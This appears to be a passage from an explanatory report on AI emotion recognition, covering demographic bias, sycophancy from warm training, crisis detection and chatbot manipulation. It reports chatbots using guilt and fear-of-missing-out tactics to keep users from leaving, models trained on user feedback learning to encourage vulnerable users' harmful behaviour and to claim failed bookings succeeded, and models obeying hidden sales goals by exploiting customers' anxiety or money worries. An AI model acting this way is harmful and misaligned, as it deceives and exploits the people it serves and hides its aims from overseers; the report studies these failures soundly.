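Some of these patterns match well-known human stereotypes. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that models attributed more anger and frustration to men, and more fear and, in most cases, sadness to women. In a 1976 experiment, people who watched the same baby's reaction tended to call it anger if they thought the baby was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) found in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* that GPT-4o also judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their facial features, as humans do.

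However, models do not reproduce every stereotype in every test. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, changed only the person's gender, and compared how often each model named each of 26 emotions for men and women. Three models, including GPT-5 mini, showed no significant differences. The other three showed four significant differences in total, none of which involved anger, fear or sadness.

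Herbert and colleagues interpret those four differences as bias, but in 155 tests at their threshold, about eight significant differences would be expected by chance alone. Their method may have missed small effects, because it did not compare the two versions of each description directly. Still, the study gives little evidence that these models change their answers much when only the gender changes. The descriptions were also more detailed than the events in the other study, so the models may have relied less on stereotypes.

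In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), researchers asked models to answer as people of different nationalities and genders. The models attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region and anger more often to men, but they attributed joy about equally across genders and regions.

Not everyone would call all such differences bias. Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that a fair model should give the same answer whatever the person's race or gender, unless these matter to the event. Herbert and colleagues concede that if men and women express emotions differently, a model could be justified in taking gender into account, though the researchers have no data on whether this is so.

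Even a real difference between groups can turn into a stereotype when a model gives only the most likely answer. Suppose that after some event, 52% of women feel mainly fear and 48% feel mainly anger, while for men the figures are reversed. A model that uses gender will answer "fear" for every woman and "anger" for every man. It will be right 52% of the time, only two percentage points more than if it ignored gender and always gave the same answer.

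### Equal accuracy and unequal treatment

Equal accuracy across groups does not prove that a system is fair. Suppose a shop tests an emotion detector on 1,000 customers from each of two groups, and it is 90% accurate for both, making 100 mistakes in each. In the first group, all the mistakes are neutral faces read as happy. In the second, they are all neutral faces read as angry. If the shop sends a security guard to anyone who seems angry, it will mistakenly send guards to 100 calm people in the second group and to nobody in the first.

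Now suppose 50 people in each group are really angry and the detector flags them all. Everyone it flags in the first group is angry, but only 50 of the 150 people it flags in the second are. A guard who trusts the detector equally for both groups will be wrong about two-thirds of the people flagged in the second.

Averages also hid a difference in the study by Dorn and colleagues of tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and General American English. GPT-4o-mini's average precision across emotions was 0.55 on all the tweets and 0.57 on those with many AAVE features. Its average recall was 0.70 and 0.69. But the model wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in the tweets with many AAVE features as in the others, and missed joy four times as often. In the other tweets, it more often detected joy that wasn't there. The two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out in the averages.

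To find such differences, developers need to report how often the system wrongly detects each emotion and how often it misses it, separately for each group. They also need to consider the consequences of these errors, since wrongly detecting anger does little harm if the only result is an apology.

### People who differ from the training examples

An AI system may misread someone whose face or voice shows emotion differently from those in its training data, even if they express themselves clearly by their own standards.

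Parkinson's disease can make a person's face less mobile and their voice quieter and more monotone. A system that relies on variation in pitch could mistake the illness for boredom or sadness. Paralysis on one side of the face can make a smile lopsided. A system could read a friendly smile like this as a sneer, because coding guides associate a one-sided tightening or raising of the lip with contempt. Some autistic people show less facial expression than others expect, or speak with an unusual rhythm or pitch. Some also avoid eye contact, which a lie detector could mistake for dishonesty.

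These examples show how errors could arise, but not how often they do. The audits by Rhue, by Khan and Stinson, and by Kamruzzaman and colleagues did not report separate results for disabled or autistic people, and there is no reason to assume that their figures for race would apply. A developer who wants to know the error rate for people with Parkinson's disease has to test the system on them, preferably at different stages of the illness.

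Models could learn to associate older people with anger from their training images. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) used two classifiers to estimate the emotions of people in a huge collection of web images. People under 30 were under-represented among faces labelled angry or disgusted, while older people were under-represented among those labelled fearful, sad or surprised. The associations were weak, however, and the classifiers may have mistaken wrinkles for expressions.

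Speech is a particular concern for people who speak other languages. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept text, images, sound and video. Accuracy differed greatly between languages, genders and age groups on the audio tasks, and generally less on the image and video tasks. The audio tasks did not include emotion recognition, but a model that mishears someone is unlikely to judge their feelings well. Dialect can also matter in writing, as the tweets show.

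### Where the errors come from

The most familiar explanation is that some groups are underrepresented in the data. Khan and Stinson examined 761 images from AffectNet and RAF-DB and found that only 4% showed people with the darkest skin tones. With so few examples, a classifier has little chance to learn how expressions look on dark skin. The researchers also had too few of these images to check whether the labels on them were biased.

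Labels depend on who assigns them. In *Own Race Eye-Gaze Bias for All Emotional Faces*, 89 people tried to recognise expressions on white and Asian faces. They did better on the white faces by about 15 percentage points for fear and nine for neutral expressions, but worse for sadness. The expressions may not have been equally clear in both sets of faces. Even so, if people like these labelled a training set, a classifier would learn their mistakes. In the study of tweets, annotators who spoke the African American dialect agreed with one another about anger more often than outsiders did (kappa 0.71 versus 0.50), but the best models usually agreed more closely with the outsiders.

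By changing only the description of a person, Kamruzzaman and colleagues showed that stereotypes can affect the answers even when the images are good and there is no expression to misjudge. Stereotypes can also enter through AI-generated training images. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) prompted eight image generators for portraits of people with different emotions, without specifying age, gender or race. The kinds of people shown varied with the emotion, in a similar way for Western and Chinese models. A classifier trained on such portraits would learn those associations.

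Finally, the list of emotions in a training dataset limits which mistakes a classifier can learn. AffectNet includes contempt and RAF-DB does not, so only a classifier trained on AffectNet can learn to call a neutral face contemptuous. An audit can also miss a bias if it leaves out an emotion. If Rhue had compared only anger scores, the study would have missed the contempt that Microsoft's system attributed to Black players.

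### What reduces the gap?

Balancing a dataset can address missing groups, but it cannot correct biased labels. If annotators label neutral Black faces as angry, adding thousands more Black faces labelled the same way will reinforce the classifier's mistake. Khan and Stinson found under-representation and bias together, but did not retrain the classifiers on balanced data to see whether the bias would shrink.

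Dorn and colleagues tested a model trained on more varied material, Latimer, which is a version of GPT-4o-mini with further training on folk tales, oral histories and community publications from around the world. The table shows each model's error rate on the dialect tweets divided by its error rate on the others, so 1 would mean equal error rates.

| Mistake | GPT-4o-mini | Latimer |
|---|---|---|
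| Wrongly detecting anger | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Wrongly detecting disgust | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Missing joy | 4.0 | 3.5 |

All three ratios improved, but Latimer still made each mistake more than twice as often in the dialect. Its overall F1 score was also slightly lower, at 0.56 against 0.59.

Using several raters helps only if the right people are among them. If everyone in the study of tweets had voted on every tweet, the nine outsiders could have outvoted the three dialect speakers. Only the speakers rated the dialect tweets, which avoided this problem.

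Telling a model to be fair seems to do little to reduce bias. Herbert and colleagues told the model Mistral to disregard any gender bias, with almost no effect. Showing it a pair of examples in which a man and a woman had the same emotions increased the number of emotions with significant gender differences from one to five.

Further training on descriptions with the genders swapped removed every significant difference between men and women, but it also made the model's answers useless. Before this training, the model assigned about three emotions to each description from a list of 26. Afterwards it assigned about 21, and never anger. A model that assigns nearly every emotion to everyone will treat men and women alike, so any test of a remedy should measure accuracy as well as fairness.

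A system could also compare a person's expressions with that person's usual ones. If a customer's resting face always gets an anger score of 0.3, the system could subtract 0.3 from later scores. This should help people whose faces or voices are unusual but consistent. It might have reduced the bias in Face++, which scored Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. It would have suited Microsoft's system less well, because subtracting an error found in ambiguous expressions would distort the scores for broad smiles, which had no gap. None of these audits tested the idea, and a shop could not use it for a first-time caller.

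The last option is for the system to give no answer when its confidence is low. This could have prevented many of the errors in Microsoft's system, which arose when expressions were ambiguous, but it would not prevent errors made with high confidence. A system can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. The models that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested refused to name an emotion in roughly 3% of cases, or about a million times, and all four refused most often when the person was Black. This may do no harm if the shop gives its standard service to everyone without a reading, but if it sends them to a queue for manual checks, Black customers will wait there most often.

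## What happens when a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's mood?

Mood adaptation means changing a system's response according to the emotional state it infers in the user. If a shop's chatbot infers that a customer with a late parcel is annoyed, it can apologise, offer a refund or hand the conversation to a member of staff. It then treats the customer's reaction as new evidence of their mood and adapts again.

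Developers program some of this adaptation. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations from its other models to safer ones, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes chatbots that first acknowledge an angry employee's feelings. This acknowledgment made people less resistant to help from a machine.

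Other adaptation comes from training. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that score well. If upset people prefer answers that take their side, the model can learn to side with anyone who sounds upset, although nobody wrote such a rule. This is one way a model can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suggest in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. They also note that OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

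A developer can read a programmed rule and switch it off, but has to test a model to find adaptations it learned in training. Either kind can also benefit the company at the user's expense, as the next section describes.

### Do people feel better?

*When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) cites a study that found more than a quarter of US adults used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. There is good evidence that chatbots can comfort people, at least briefly. Researchers at Manchester and Durham universities compared human-written messages of support with ones from three chatbots: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4o. The messages responded to everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house.

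The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports that 1,233 people took part in five studies without being told who had written each message. In situations involving anger or fear, participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive than the human ones, and the chatbots' messages helped them feel calmer or happier. For sadness, chatbot and human messages worked equally well.

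The chatbots' advantage seems to have come from practical advice. Adding or removing an acknowledgement of the person's feelings made no difference, but specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a next step, helped whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. So a working refund link may help the parcel customer more than "I understand how frustrating this must be".

*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the research, lists two main measures: how supportive a message seemed and how much people's feelings improved. Neither account reports a follow-up, so the findings concern immediate reactions. The chatbots also responded to situations the researchers had described, so the studies did not test whether chatbots could infer a mood.

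Other research is more mixed. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which a conversational program reduced symptoms of both. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes another in which AI companions improved users' mental health but may have harmed their relationships with other people. In Laine Perfas's interview, the psychologist Anat Perry suggests a possible reason, which is that a chatbot is always on your side, whereas a friend will sometimes say that you were wrong and should apologise.

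People's beliefs about who is comforting them can matter too. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, people rated AI responses as more empathetic when a label falsely attributed them to a human. In the Manchester research, many people correctly guessed that a message came from an AI, but this did not seem to reduce its benefit, perhaps because a guess has less effect than an explicit label.

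### Does warmth make answers less accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training a model to sound kinder makes it less accurate. They released a first version of the study in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 under a more cautious title.

The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They then compared each warm model with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

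Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest on the medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on general knowledge (4.9). The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) both give a range of 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes particular models and tasks, since it is well above the average.

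The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user said they were sad. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and it shrank to 5.2 points when the user showed admiration or deference towards the model. Warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The users in these tests stated their feelings, so the errors did not come from misreading a subtle cue.

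Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check whether any extra training would have had the same effect. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

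Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth is not the main cause. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on different versions of them, including one with the original replies and one with warm replies. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Llama's score on common falsehoods, for example, fell from 74% to 65% with either version. On the four tests the two studies share, the models trained on warm replies did better than those trained on the original replies in seven of twelve comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the mismatch between the casual training conversations and the test questions.

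The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues trained only models of about eight billion parameters, on almost ten times as many conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on larger models. Small models may suffer more from any further training. Shi and colleagues' reply therefore casts doubt on how much of the damage to small models comes from warmth, but it does not explain why larger models got worse after warm training but not after cold training.

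Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions. They tested two original models and four that they had trained on examples closer to the test questions. All six became more honest, by 5 to 24 points, and slightly less sycophantic, so an emotional message does not always make a model more agreeable. However, five of the six got worse at medical reasoning.

### Detecting a crisis

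Distress is the hardest state for a chatbot to adapt to because it is rare, people may hide it, and a mistake can be fatal. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

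OpenAI writes detailed guides that describe mental health conversations and how a model should respond, checks them with mental health experts, and uses them to train and test its models. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 scored 91% for compliance with the desired behaviour, up from 77% for the previous version. For other mental health conversations, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

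OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. The scores therefore understate how well the models do in ordinary use. They also exaggerate the improvement, because this choice of cases put the older models at a disadvantage. The standard for scoring is imperfect too, since clinicians agreed with each other about the responses only 71% to 77% of the time.

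These scores measure how well a model responds, not how many people in danger the system detects. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting more of them means more false alarms, but its announcement doesn't give the rate of missed cases or false alarms. To see why this trade-off is hard, suppose a detector catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is right, 1,500 of every million users would be at risk. The detector would catch 1,350 of them and miss 150, but it would also flag 9,985 people who were not at risk, so only about 12% of its alerts would be correct.

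The 0.15% figure is uncertain for the same reason. If the method behind it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the total. Missed cases would lower the figure.

Other evidence suggests that chatbots handle questions about suicide better when the risk is very low or very high than when it is in between. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* describes a study in which researchers asked three chatbots 30 hypothetical questions, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.

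Common Sense Media found that Claude offers crisis resources when users signal suicidal thoughts, but often misjudges whether to give them information, listen or refer them for help. According to Partnership on AI (2026), the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what counts as an appropriate response.

### A missed crisis and a false alarm

A chatbot can fail someone in a crisis even when the person says plainly what is wrong. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend. She later died by suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) says that ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it also did not report the danger, as a human therapist would have had to.

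The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI. *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* reports that his conversations included 377 messages flagged for self-harm, but these signs did not lead to help in time. Similarly, the voice systems that recognised a caller's distress still hung up.

OpenAI now lets parents receive alerts about their teenagers, and since May 2026 adults have been able to choose a "Trusted Contact". OpenAI says that if automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the conversation and decide whether to send a brief notification.

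Each step can fail. In Common Sense Media's tests, alerts to parents often arrived more than 24 hours late. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported further failures in October 2026. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. NPR says that someone in crisis may struggle to set up a Trusted Contact.

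A false alarm usually does less harm, but it still does some. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering, which could leave someone frightened by a symptom without the information they need. A mistaken alert to a parent could expose a private conversation and make a teenager less willing to ask for help.

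According to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025), OpenAI accepts that its alerts to parents may include false alarms. Whether this is reasonable depends on the response to each alert. If 12% of alerts are correct, responding to all of them is worthwhile only if a missed crisis is more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm (0.88 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 7.3), even assuming that the response always prevents the harm. Showing a helpline number easily meets that standard, but sending the police might not. In 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

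### When a wrong guess confirms itself

A chatbot's reply affects the user's next message, so a mistake about the user's mood can produce evidence that seems to support it. Suppose a shop's chatbot estimates a 60% chance that a customer is annoyed about a parcel. It writes "I can tell you're upset", and the customer replies sharply.

Suppose 80% of annoyed customers normally send a sharp message at this point, compared with 20% of the others. When the customer sends one, the chatbot uses the same method as for inferring goals. It multiplies 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and raises its estimate that the customer is annoyed from 60% to 86%. But people who are not upset may dislike being told that they are. If 60% of them would reply sharply to that remark, the second product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the estimate should be only 67%. The chatbot is overconfident because it ignored the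 effect of its own remark. The customer may now be annoyed with the chatbot, in which case another apology for the delay won't help.

Even a gentle reply can reinforce a chatbot's misreading of a user's mood. If a chatbot mistakes tiredness for sadness and asks what is making the user sad, the user may look for something sad to mention. A system that often mistakes calm Black customers for angry ones would have such exchanges with them more often than with white customers. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, warn that feedback loops could worsen the misreading of whole groups.

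The harm can be far more serious when a chatbot goes along with a delusion. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. Ifländer and colleagues argue that such harm can build up over many messages, none of which looks bad enough to flag. OpenAI says its newer models were over 95% reliable in tests of difficult long conversations.

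Ifländer and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from the chats of users who had come to harm. Over 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Because the analysis covered only these users, it cannot show how common the problem is or whether sycophancy caused the harm. It also doesn't show that a chatbot's wrong guess about a user's mood led to exchanges that seemed to confirm the guess. To test that, researchers could randomly vary the chatbot's initial guess, then compare its later estimates with how users said they felt.

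### Showing, asking and keeping the facts the same

Users can correct a wrong guess only if they know about it. OpenAI says ChatGPT tells users it may notify their Trusted Contact when it flags a conversation for human review. OpenAI was less open about switching models. When it introduced switching in 2025, ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. A chatbot could display its estimate of the user's mood throughout a conversation, much as TalkTuner does for age and education, but some people would find this intrusive or change how they wrote.

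Asking a question is often better than stating a guess about the user's feelings. A shop can learn what it needs to know by asking "Would you like a refund or a replacement?" Questions can also help in a crisis, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says clearly that this is not happening, suggests ways to calm down and seek help, and asks what feels most frightening. But people do not always answer honestly. Rottenberg, for example, hid her suicidal thoughts even from her therapist.

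A chatbot can also change its tone while keeping the facts the same, for example by speaking more gently to an upset customer but giving the same delivery date. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it achieved its best general knowledge score. Telling it to be warm about everything lowered the score from 73% to 62%.

Instructions alone are not enough, however. Even with the most effective instruction, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time on a sycophancy test. Ibrahim and colleagues had told GPT-4o to preserve the facts when it rewrote the training replies, but the models trained on those replies still became less accurate. Developers therefore need to check a chatbot's answers by asking the same question in messages that express different moods and comparing the facts. Some differences will be justified,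 since a person who says they want to die may need help more urgently than the information they asked for.

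## Can inferred emotions be used to manipulate people?

A chatbot can use a customer's worry about money for or against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the airline's AI assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

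### Help, persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation influences a person by exploiting their emotions or weaknesses, and it serves someone else's ends over the person's own considered interests. We can distinguish it from help or ordinary persuasion by asking whose interests the influence serves, whether it is open, and whether the person can easily refuse.

A shop that offers an annoyed customer a refund does well on all three tests. A shop that says "We'd rather you took a voucher, and we'll add $20 if you do" is acting in its own interest, but this is persuasion because the customer can see what the shop wants and say no. The airline's advice benefits the airline, and the customer can't see the instruction behind it. The customer can still insist on the refund, but has been given a false reason not to.

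Hidden influence that benefits the person is harder to classify. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. They count this as a harm even if the person ends up better off, whereas the test in EU law is significant harm. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) treat whether influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong as separate questions, so a hidden aim can be good for the user. Both groups probably wouldn't object to a chatbot that speaks more gently to a distressed user without saying so, if it gives the same facts and leaves the choice to the user.

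### When a user says goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied what happens when people try to leave companion apps, which offer AI characters for friendship or romance. Two of these apps, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The researchers found that nearly a quarter of users of three apps said goodbye before leaving. A goodbye is an explicit cue, so an app can respond to it without detecting any emotion.

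The researchers opened fresh conversations on six apps. In each one, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, said goodbye using a message from a prepared list, and recorded the chatbot's reply. They did this 200 times per app, for 1,200 farewells in total. Two people then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

One version of the paper reports that 43% of the replies were manipulative, and another reports 37.4%. The lower figure is the average for five apps, which produced 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. It excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app that produced none in 200. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Excluding both Flourish and Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five, gives 347 out of 800, or 43%. This may be the source of the higher figure, although the match could be a coincidence. Rates for the five apps ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59%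 for PolyBuzz, so any average depends heavily on which apps it includes.

The researchers tested the tactics in experiments whose methods and analyses they had registered in advance. In one, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

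| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A polite goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
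| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics tested kept people in the conversation longer. The hint that they would miss something was the most effective, and it produced the widely reported rise of "up to 14x" in messages. That figure is the increase over the neutral reply, so the total was nearly 16 times as high. However, the baseline was almost zero, so the average participant sent only about three extra messages. They stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

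The hint of something more to say made participants curious, while the other tactics made some of them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In 75% of 250 conversations where people had replied to a manipulative farewell, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were also polite to the chatbot. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

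Some of the tactics also carry risks for the company. Claims of hurt and pretended restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit the app, criticise it to others and consider the company legally liable. The hint of something more, the most effective tactic, did not significantly raise any of these, although people did recognise it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company could therefore use it with little fear of a backlash. However, these were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and regular users might react differently after seeing the same tactic repeatedly. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

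### Manipulation that nobody planned

The farewell study does not establish whether developers wrote these tactics into their apps or the models learned them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning alone can produce manipulation. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations rated thumbs up or thumbs down by simulated users.

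In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot also received a description of each user's character, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others sensible advice. The researchers report that this still happened when the descriptions did not present gameable users as gullible.

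A simplified example shows why training produces this result. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that distinguishes the two groups and gives each the response it prefers gets all 1,000. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying the 20 vulnerable users, even though nobody instructed it to. A developer who checked a random sample of its conversations would find good advice in about 98% of them.

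In other conversations, users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted that a booking had failed, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

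The users in this study were language models following instructions, so the results show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it occurs in real products. The researchers argue that a small minority of real users rewarding harmful answers is enough to produce it. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions, though those models did not target particular people.

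*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the improvement of a chatbot already in public use, gives developers more reason for caution. The chatbot's developers could predict which replies would earn a thumbs up or keep a user talking, and these predictions largely agreed with their main measure of quality. But they found the predictions unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so a model trained on these signals could learn to flatter. The developers used the predictions only as one factor in choosing among candidate replies.

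*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studied models that competed to win over simulated audiences, and also found that competition could make their behaviour worse. It notes that real people might be harder to fool because they can check claims and penalise invented ones. It is still unknown whether models learn from real users' feedback to target vulnerable people.

### A hidden sales goal

A business can also create the problem with a one-sentence instruction. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a voucher or a refund. They recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, then told it to promote the other one. Fourteen of the 15 models did so. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the assigned option rose from 14% to 54%. It reached 69% when the instructions also offered points for success and told the model to consider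 what the customer believed, wanted and feared. GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, pushing the assigned option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

To find out whether the models exploited vulnerability, the researchers changed one sentence of the customer's message. For example, "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" became "I feel calm about this and can take my time". They then calculated:

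targeting = (rise in exploitation for the anxious customer) − (rise in exploitation for the calm customer)

Here, a reply is exploitative if it uses the customer's situation as a reason to accept the offer or to pressure them into accepting it. Suppose the sales goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 20% for anxious customers and from 1% to 9% for calm ones. The targeting effect is the difference between the two rises, 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. If we didn't subtract the rise for calm customers, we could mistake a model that was pushy with everyone for one that singled out anxious people.

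In the nine open models, the real effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 points for money trouble. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of these two weaknesses. But the models exploited customers who said they understood little slightly less than those who said they knew the subject. The customers stated their feelings outright, and a system that had to infer anxiety from a voice would make more mistakes. The study also did not measure whether any real customer would have taken the advice.

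### Advertising and teenagers' moods

Concern about selling to people in a vulnerable mood predates today's chatbots. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported that, according to a leaked document, Facebook could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless", or needed a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people expressed themselves, relied on anonymous, combined data and had never been used to target advertisements.

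Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, disputed this account before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. In one of her examples, a girl who deleted a selfie might see an advertisement for a beauty product. Facebook's parent company, Meta, said her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

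The public evidence does not settle who is right. The document suggests that Facebook promoted its ability to detect moods, but it does not prove that Facebook sold advertisements on that basis. The testimony comes from an insider, but the company denies it. Neither the document nor the testimony shows that advertisements are more effective when teenagers feel low.

A deleted selfie is an implicit cue, but only weak evidence of low self-esteem, since people also delete blurred photographs. Advertisers can still profit from weak evidence. Suppose that 10% of teenagers feel insecure at a given moment, but 20% of those who have just deleted a selfie do. An advertiser who assumed that everyone in the second group was insecure would be wrong about 80% of them, but would reach twice as many insecure teenagers per advertisement as one who targeted teenagers at random. The software could also target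 this group without estimating an emotion, by learning that people who delete selfies buy more make-up.

### How much does personal information add?

Manipulation would be a greater danger if knowing more about people made them much easier to influence, but experiments have given mixed results on whether it does. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people. According to Jiang and colleagues, it was as persuasive as a human opponent, and more persuasive when it had personal information about the person it was debating. The same year, Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation in large experiments on political persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues report that persuasiveness in those experiments depended mainly on how many facts the model's replies contained.

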